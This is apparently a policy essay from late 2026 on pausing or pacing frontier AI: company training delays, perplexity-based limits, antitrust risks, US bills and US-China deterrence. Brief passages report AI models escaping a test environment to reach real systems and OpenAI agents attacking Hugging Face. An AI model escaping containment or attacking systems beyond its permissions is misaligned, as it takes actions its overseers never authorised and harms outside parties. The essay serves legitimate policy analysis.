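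3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Working with the evaluators was the only step within Anthropic's power, and Amodei immediately committed the company to it. Anthropic had begun working with them by November. The public endorsements by Altman, Musk and Hassabis did not commit any of them to a date or a limit.

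Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had got out of a badly configured test environment and reached real systems. According to 北京商报, it responded by moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, freezing some of its training environments and suspending nonessential training.

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from advancing the frontier to projects such as alignment. Anthropic continued to sell its existing models.

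*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A three-month lead over an American rival would cover two six-week delays, and a lead of 6 to 12 months over China would cover four to eight. An American company that wants to go slower therefore has to worry about its American rivals first.

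A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pre-training one set of models and been about to spend its computing power on post-training anyway. Another reader replied that if the company were using the announcement to hide that it was racing ahead, someone would probably reveal it. Evaluators with the same access as employees could check this, though neither reader could.

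Even if the delay is real, it applies to only one stage of development. Four days after Amodei's announcement, his co-founder Jared Kaplan opposed a different proposal, arguing that companies forbidden to do more pre-training would do more reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for good outputs. His argument also applies to Anthropic's delay, but less strongly, because some of the staff the company moved to safety work had been working on reinforcement learning.

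Anthropic also promised to try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei describes this as a small first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. If the company trained four such models a year, the wait would take up only about two of the thirteen weeks between models, and researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. The main value of the wait may be that it sets aside a fixed period for testing a model before it is used to improve later ones.

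### OpenAI's proposed limits

Later on November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence that could loosen over time, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold. Constantin reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity to tell when a model has reached a threshold. A language model predicts text one fragment at a time, giving each possible next fragment a probability. Its loss on each fragment is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the fragment that actually came next, and the average loss is called the log-perplexity. A lower log-perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores on November 22. The last column of this table converts them into the typical probability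 given to the correct fragment, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

| Stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Models begin to solve hard open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Pachocki expects abilities that nobody can yet foresee | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The scores come from *OpenAI又想叫暂停* (苏, 2026), another Chinese news report. They show how hard it would be to choose a limit, since ten percentage points separate a fluent chatbot from a system that solves problems mathematicians could not. The next change Pachocki expects is no further away than GPT-4 was from GPT-3.5.

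A limit on perplexity does have one advantage over a limit on training compute, which better methods gradually make obsolete. A model trained more efficiently would get a better perplexity score and so reach the limit sooner. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

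Kaplan raised two serious problems in a reply on December 4, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The first is that each company measures its models on its own private code, so a score of 0.76 at OpenAI doesn't mean the same as 0.76 at Anthropic. Companies could solve this by sharing a test, provided they kept it out of their training data. The second, harder problem is that a limit based on perplexity alone would miss differences that come from training after the stage perplexity measures. Such a limit would have treated OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 as equals because they have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, even though later training left them at 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

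OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check the scores or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education writer Stephen Downes called OpenAI's statement "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This is a little unfair, since a requirement to prove safeguards before each advance could be very strict, depending on the missing details.

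### Whether the frontier slowed

The companies' announcements cover everything from stopped training runs to suggestions for other people.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Step | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI | Stop work on Astra that fails stricter security rules | Done; the model was out by September 11 |
| September 12 | Anthropic | Admit embedded evaluators | Begun |
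| September 12 | Anthropic | Coordinate the pace among democracies, then globally | Proposed |
| September 20 | OpenAI | Stop training its newest models | Done, for 11 days |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Delay pre-training until at least January | Under way |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Wait 14 days before using new models to improve later ones | Promised |
| November 30 | OpenAI | Limit how far AI may exceed people | Proposed |

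Public releases showed no sign of a slowdown. Meta introduced its most capable models on October 12. On October 28, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in the rankings of the independent tester Artificial Analysis, scoring nine points more than the model before it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and it took over first place. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, its fourth model in seven weeks. Hassabis had endorsed a slower pace in September, so his company's release schedule is evidence that an endorsement alone changes little.

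These releases don't prove that the pauses failed, because companies had probably done much of the work on these models before September. A model whose pre-training starts in January will not reach customers for months. But OpenAI's internal figures show no slowdown. Its pre-training loss fell noticeably faster in 2026 than before, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term research and more computing power, with AI's own contribution still small.

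The pauses were also too short to have much effect. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI research now moves 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI's help. At that rate, a company that stopped all research for six weeks in a year would still average about 1.5 times the unaided speed. Anthropic stopped much less research than that. In Gan's model of competing companies, the dangerous period lasts 18 months if they race and 69 if they coordinate. A six-week delay would extend the 18 months to a little over 19.

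OpenAI's pause also did not lead the other companies to pause. In Gan's model, rivals slow down at least partly, but there is no public sign that OpenAI's rivals slowed down at all in September. Google began its series of releases around the time OpenAI resumed training. Anthropic's delay came two months later, and Amodei did not present it as a response to OpenAI's pause.

Frontier AI development had not measurably slowed by early December 2026. The companies had shown they could stop for days or weeks when they saw a specific danger, which was more than any of them had done in 2023, though less than most supporters of a slowdown want.

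### Customers, investors and competition law

Both companies say that holding back has a competitive cost, and Altman and Brockman call the cost of OpenAI's September pause "real". Neither company has published a figure. Holding back hurts a company because customers can quickly switch to a better model, and because falling behind in research leaves it with a weaker system to help with the next round. OpenAI wants shared rules partly so that cautious companies don't fall behind reckless ones.

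Investors add to the pressure. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, written before the pacing essays, argued that selling shares to the public would inevitably weaken control over how Anthropic behaves. The company's October filing partly addresses this concern. Fortune reported that public shareholders would have almost no control, because a single share held through a company of the founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything. Public shareholders couldn't vote to cancel a delay, but they could decline to buy more shares, and Anthropic's computing costs are too high for it to ignore that. The arrangement also lets seven co-founders decide whether to delay, though the decision affects everyone.

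Competition law restricts what the companies can do together. On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. American law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they sell because, as with price fixing, customers get less for their money. A company may still slow down alone, and rivals may lawfully do similar things if they have not agreed to.

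The subscribers would therefore have to show that the leaders agreed on something and didn't merely express similar opinions. The releases of October and November make such an agreement less plausible. But even a weak lawsuit can make lawyers nervous about further conversations between companies, including the most important ones, about speed. Anthropic can admit evaluators or delay its own model without asking anyone, but it can't agree with OpenAI and Google to train more slowly without legal risk, and models of the race suggest that such an agreement would do the most good.

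Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He has asked for a narrow waiver for talks about safety, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. They may both be right, because sharing the results of safety tests is much easier to defend in court than agreeing to limit the pace of development. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The government would have to want a slowdown before it helped to arrange one, and in September President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

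### Whether companies should set their own pace

Antitrust experts have good reason to be wary of an exemption, because a rule that holds every company at its current position benefits the leader most. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". He presents this as the condition that makes a slowdown possible, but a smaller company hoping to catch up might call it protection from competition.

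Karpf's doubts about industry self-regulation were mainly about Anthropic, which was leading when it called for a slower pace. 苏 reports that some critics suspected OpenAI, which had fallen behind, of proposing a common limit to gain time. Pachocki published his proposal 13 days after Anthropic released the model that took first place. Critics can find a selfish motive for any company that proposes a limit, whether to protect a lead or to catch up, so finding one is little help in judging whether the limit is a good idea.

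Companies that oppose restrictions also have commercial interests. In July nearly every major technology company signed a letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort, OpenAI joined after a short delay, and Anthropic didn't sign. Free models compete with the ones Anthropic sells and run on the chips Nvidia sells.

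A company's sacrifices are useful evidence of its sincerity. OpenAI abandoned a training run and published figures that help its competitors see where it stands. Anthropic moved staff away from the work that gives it its lead. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that people still accuse it of hype or of trying to capture its regulators. But these sacrifices are modest beside what the companies say is at stake. Transformer complained of the same mismatch, pointing out that Amodei warned about undemocratic countries with large data centers while letting those countries invest in Anthropic.

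A reader of StanislavKrym's post defends doing no more than this with the example of a company that thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. By the company's own estimate, stopping alone would make the world less safe, so it should ask everyone to slow down and keep building until they do. The reasoning is valid, but an equally confident rival can reason the same way. If every company believes it is the safest, none of them stops, even though at most one of them is right.

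The companies partly accept that they should not decide alone. OpenAI says that society must determine how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Amodei wants legislation that would make his voluntary measures mandatory, with outside evaluators to confirm compliance. These positions are better than asking for trust, but until such rules become law, each company still chooses its own tests, how long to delay and when to resume.

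### Why supporters of a halt want more

Amodei considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI before democracies do, the benefits are great, and he believes careful developers can build it safely. People who reject the third reason see little value in his plan, because a slower race still ends with somebody building a system they think nobody can control.

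They would also object to what the plan allows in the meantime. Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research. Anthropic accepts that AI will help to build its successors, and only waits 14 days before first using a new model for that purpose. OpenAI intends to loosen its limits. Neither company has named a level of capability at which it would stop and stay stopped, whatever its rivals did.

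Supporters of a halt can still use some of what the companies have built. Evaluators who can confirm that a company is training slowly could also confirm that it has stopped. In September, OpenAI stopped training its newest models while ChatGPT kept running and customers kept paying. Hendrycks proposes that the whole industry do roughly the same indefinitely.

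## Laws and agreements between states

Companies have voluntarily paused for a few weeks, but a halt of several years would need governments, which can bind companies that disagree and make promises to other countries. The usual objection is that a government that restrained its own developers would give the lead to a country that didn't.

### If one country stops

Some people who raise this objection fear that a less careful developer will build AGI and lose control of it. Others fear that the developer will keep control, which would give an authoritarian government the most powerful technology in the world. Amodei seems mainly concerned about the authoritarian government when he writes that not building AI may place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

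The two fears rest on nearly opposite assumptions about alignment. It matters a great deal whose company builds a superintelligence if even careless developers can control it, but hardly at all if nobody can. Someone who thinks alignment is difficult but achievable by careful people has reason to hold both fears, and the objection is strongest for that person.

Scher and colleagues think an American pause might gain six months, and Amodei gives a similar figure for the American lead. Both figures estimate how long Chinese companies would need to catch up with today's American models. But the value of the pause depends on how fast those companies could then go on to reach superintelligence.

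Suppose American companies are two years away from superintelligence, and Chinese companies are six months behind them. If the Americans stopped permanently and the Chinese continued at the American pace, superintelligence would arrive in two and a half years, so the halt would delay it by six months. If the Chinese could only go half as fast, it would arrive in five years, a delay of three years.

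The pace of Chinese developers depends largely on chips, and China has far fewer than the United States. An American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been renting such chips abroad. The Business Times, relying on unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. This is one company's guess, and Moonshot has reason to exaggerate the harm. If American companies stopped developing more advanced models, Chinese developers would also have no newer American models to copy.

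Chips still reach China illegally, however. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes angry hearings in Congress about Nvidia chips diverted through the company Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive said he had been unaware of the diversion. If the Chinese government saw its rivals stop developing AGI, it might also pool its chips in one national project.

An American halt might gain more than six months. But whoever had not stopped would still build superintelligence, so most supporters of a halt want it to be mutual.

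### Why a rival might agree

Hunt argues that an arms race in superintelligence endangers even the countries that are winning it. Armed forces are building AI into their own systems, and a government that lost control of those systems would damage its own security. He writes that no nation has an interest in that outcome. Countries also have a stake in each other's caution. If an American company lost control of a superintelligence, people in China would die too, and the Chinese government could prevent this only by persuading the Americans to stop.

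Hunt's reply answers the fear of a careless developer better than the fear of an authoritarian government controlling a superintelligence. A leader who thinks there is a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, and that control would bring lasting dominance, may decide to take the risk. The reply therefore works only on leaders who think the chance of failure is high, or who value their country's survival much more than dominance.

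According to Scher and colleagues, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt. They think understanding the danger would change that. This may be too hopeful, since some of the people who understand the danger best run AI companies and keep developing the technology. Scher and colleagues also concede that the United States would give up its technological lead under their proposed agreement. China would give up the chance to overtake it. These losses on both sides might mean the bargain is fair, but they might also give both countries a reason not to sign.

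Official Chinese statements leave it unclear whether China would agree to forgo superintelligence. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI, and the "AI Plus" plan that the government issued the next month is mainly about getting businesses and public services to use AI widely. A government with those priorities might not mind giving up superintelligence if it could keep the useful products. But DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, openly aims to build AGI, and Beijing has not stopped it. China also gives up little by offering to cooperate on AI while American companies are ahead.

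### Three alternatives to a mutual halt

Alternatively, the United States could keep its lead and use the time it provides to work on safety. American companies would race until they were comfortably ahead, then slow down for as long as their lead lasted. Restricting China's supply of chips would lengthen that period. Amodei wants something close to this, though he would seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

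The lead may be too short, as Lifland argues, and it is also hard to measure. Governments can compare released models, but both sides may have stronger ones that they haven't released. A spy who copied the weights could end a year's lead in an afternoon. Combining export controls with diplomacy is also awkward, because China would have to cooperate with a policy meant to keep it behind. Amodei could answer that a country that is behind has more reason to bargain. That may be true for a while, but the controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, and foreign inspectors would find its chips harder to count than those from a few well-known factories.

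Another proposal is for the leading countries to build advanced AI in one international project. No country would have to cut corners to beat a rival, and every member could see what the others were doing. Supporters add that members would gain about as much economically from a shared system as from separate ones, with less risk of a war over who builds it first.

The main criticism is that a joint project would remove the race without solving alignment. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". A project under pressure to show results could build a system that its scientists couldn't control. If they could control it, whoever ran the project would have enormous power and no competitor. The members would still have to check that nobody was running a secret project, which takes most of the verification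 that a halt would need. Scher and colleagues still list a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for ending their halt, so it would come after alignment research had succeeded.

Deterrence requires the least trust. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, predicts that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI. Spies might begin by interfering with training runs. If that failed, rivals could attack the data centers with hacking or, as a last resort, missiles. Each state would know this and so would not make the attempt. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argues that it already describes the great powers' position. To make deterrence more stable, it recommends that governments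 agree on the order in which responses would escalate, and that they build data centers away from cities.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on what would trigger a response. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, an attempt at superintelligence looks much like ordinary AI development, so a state might recognize the decisive step only afterward. Fear of missing that step gives a government reason to strike early, which in turn gives its rivals reason to hide their work. Sabotage is also limited because researchers whose data center has been destroyed still know what they learned there. Deterrence would also permit any development that rivals tolerated, including development that ended in an accident.

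Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that these dangers exist whether or not anyone writes them down. That is a fair defense of deterrence as a description, but as a plan it depends on rivals reading each other's intentions correctly when that is hardest. Hendrycks has since called for an indefinite pause.

### What American measures would stop

The five companies developing the most advanced AI are all American or American-owned, so an American law could restrain all of them. It would also help with diplomacy, since the United States couldn't keep a promise to China without the power to make its own companies comply.

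| Measure | What it would stop | Who would enforce it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nothing; companies promise controls and audits | The companies | Signed September 29; not law |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Models the government finds dangerous | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model without approval | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Announced December 3 |
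| SAFE AI Act | Release of dangerous models, and possibly growth in capability beyond a set rate | The Commerce Department, with evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence permanently, and advanced AI until safety rules exist | A new federal department | Proposed in September |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to improve the next one, for 60 to 90 days | The government, in a way not yet specified | An idea without a bill |

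The only measure in force is an accord that President Trump signed with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of it. The title is misleading because Trump had told federal agencies that day to call all AI "super intelligence", and the accord does not limit superintelligence in the usual sense.

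Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. The White House has since given developers until December 31 to hire their outside auditors. That deadline puts more pressure on them than the text alone would suggest, but a company that hired an auditor and ignored the findings would break no law.

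Congress has moved slowly, but the bills before it have become much stronger. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September and that none had reached the floor of the House of Representatives. The original FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed in July, would have required audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk from the largest developers. Its sponsors also wanted uniform national standards to replace differing state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte, a Republican, has not signed on to it.

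Hashim and colleagues compare this version with two newer proposals. All three would have a regulator in the Commerce Department set up tests for advanced models. The FRONTIER Act is the loosest, because it contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on December 3 (Targeted News Service), would require companies to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Both bills would rely on independent organizations to do the testing.

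The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use, so it would also cover models that are never released. Developers would be liable when their models harmed outsiders by doing something unintended. Most relevant to a slowdown, the draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or the resources used to develop them. The center could also require a minimum of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A limit on capability growth set close to zero would amount to a halt, though a court might not accept that the act allows one, and none of the sponsors has proposed it.

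The sponsors describe the draft more modestly. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, emphasizes clear rules, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Representative Celeste Maloy is the draft's only Republican sponsor.

The draft's biggest problem is how long most of its measures would take to start. The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the others would start 18 months after the act became law, which would be July 2028 if it became law in January 2027. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human researchers before then, so the limits on automated research might begin after companies had automated it.

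Sanders and Casar's bill is the only one that would itself stop development. Besides superintelligence, it would outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to the magazine Reason. In November Casar described a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress, which suggests even he doesn't expect the full bill to pass soon.

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will control both houses of that Congress, but Trump would still have to sign any bill unless two thirds of each house voted to override him. In September he ruled out slowing AI development.

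### How much a waiting period would gain

Amodei's proposals of November 30 are principles for a law rather than a draft of one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, lists five. Risks would be assessed whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use one internally. The government or licensed outsiders would test models and could block training as well as release. Outside evaluators would work inside each company. A much stronger model could help to improve the next one only after a wait of 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days that Anthropic has promised to try. Finally, a model could pass certain thresholds only if its safety had kept up with its abilities.

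In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the waiting period in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delay is longer than a single wait because a company would have to wait again with each new AI model. It is still short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

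Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If each day of waiting gains about two days, even a 90-day rule would gain only around six months. These figures come from one model of a process nobody has observed, but in most models a waiting period would slow development much less than its length suggests if the older tools are nearly as good. Amodei's thresholds could gain far more time, since they would block a model until it was safe enough, however long that took. Their effect depends on who sets them and where, which he hasn't settled.

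Anthropic's lobbying has been less ambitious than the proposals of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating among legislators. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Amodei published his much stricter principles six weeks later. The criticism may have influenced him, or his essays and Anthropic's lobbying may serve different purposes. The bill that Anthropic supports in the next Congress will be better evidence of its position than his essays or the October draft.

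### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

No written agreement between the United States and China limits how capable AI may become. Their clearest joint commitment on AI dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The commitment isn't a treaty, and it covers only one use of AI, which neither side is known to have wanted.

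After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Amodei welcomed the channel as a step toward cooperation. It could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, such as Beijing mistaking a break-in by an American company's runaway agents for an attack by the American government. But officials can report only what they know, and OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The channel also doesn't limit AI development in either country.

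Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and most of what is known about the outcome comes from remarks. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, without saying what these would be. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that this appeared in no written statement from the talks. China's account included the principle that AI should stay "always under human control". Taken literally, this principle would forbid building a superintelligence that nobody could control, but it would also let each government decide for itself whether its AI was under control.

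Hunt thinks past treaties justify more hope than this. He cites a nuclear agreement of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of countries have ratified. He wants Britain to lead efforts towards a moratorium on superintelligence, as it helped to negotiate treaties on land mines and nuclear proliferation. He also points to Britain's early rules on in vitro fertilization as an example of regulating a technology before it had fully developed. Britain could host talks and draft a text, and it has a respected institute for testing AI. But a halt most needs American and Chinese consent, which Britain could not supply.

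Treaties like those can also take years to negotiate and bring into force. The United States and the Soviet Union took six years, with interruptions, to negotiate their 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, and the United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, and it took effect in 1997. On the AI Futures Project's timeline, a treaty negotiated at that speed would come too late.

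Scher and colleagues would therefore build up to their agreement in stages, starting with openness and measures to increase trust. The incident channel fits among these early steps. Their plan requires the two governments, friendly or not, to move from discussing accidents to counting each other's chips, which neither has publicly offered to do.

### States that refuse

Even an agreement between the United States and China would leave other countries free to keep developing AGI. Scher and colleagues expect most to join because the two powers have so much influence and would offer members security and access to computing for permitted uses. Countries that stayed out would face controls on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. These controls could be enough for most countries, since few have many advanced chips and hardly any could make their own.

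If a country continued anyway, members could restrict its trade, freeze its assets, refuse visas to its citizens and appeal to the United Nations Security Council. If these measures failed, or there was no time for them, the draft would allow "Protective Actions", including sabotage by hacking, seizing chips, and military strikes on data centers. A government that took such action would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. It could not annex territory or overthrow another government, and the agreement's council would review its actions.

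Scher and colleagues make this threat explicit because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the rules. There are precedents for carrying out such a threat. American and Israeli hackers reportedly destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 with a program called Stuxnet, and the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, which suggests that attacks could undermine a system that depends on inspection.

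The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft cites the right of self-defense in the United Nations Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, however dangerous it may be. Members would promise not to retaliate against one another's protective actions or treat them as aggression, but a country that never signed would not be bound by that promise and would probably regard a missile aimed at its data center as the start of a war.

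A member might also attack a harmless project by mistake. Under the draft, a single member with "credible evidence" may act before the council's review, so the unilateralist's curse applies again. If twenty governments each had an independent 5% chance of misreading the same harmless project, there would be a 64% chance that at least one saw grounds for an attack. Most would lack the means or the will to attack, and the draft tries to slow them down by requiring an accused member to reply within five days. Requiring the council's approval before any strike would make mistaken attacks less likely, but it would also let one member protect a guilty ally.

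A superpower that went back on an agreement to halt or slow AGI development would be much harder to stop than a country without nuclear weapons. Countries have bombed suspected nuclear programs in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had nuclear weapons. Nobody has tried this against a nuclear power, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Each would have to weigh the danger of the other's AI project against the risk of nuclear war, and might wait too long or start a war over a project that would have failed anyway.

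The draft makes such a change of mind easier in one respect, because it leaves the chips in place so that people can keep using existing AI. A country that left the agreement could start training again almost immediately. Scher and colleagues considered a stricter version in which governments would dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. A country that then abandoned the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving the others time to respond without bombs. They chose the milder version because it preserves safe uses of AI and seemed more likely to win political support.
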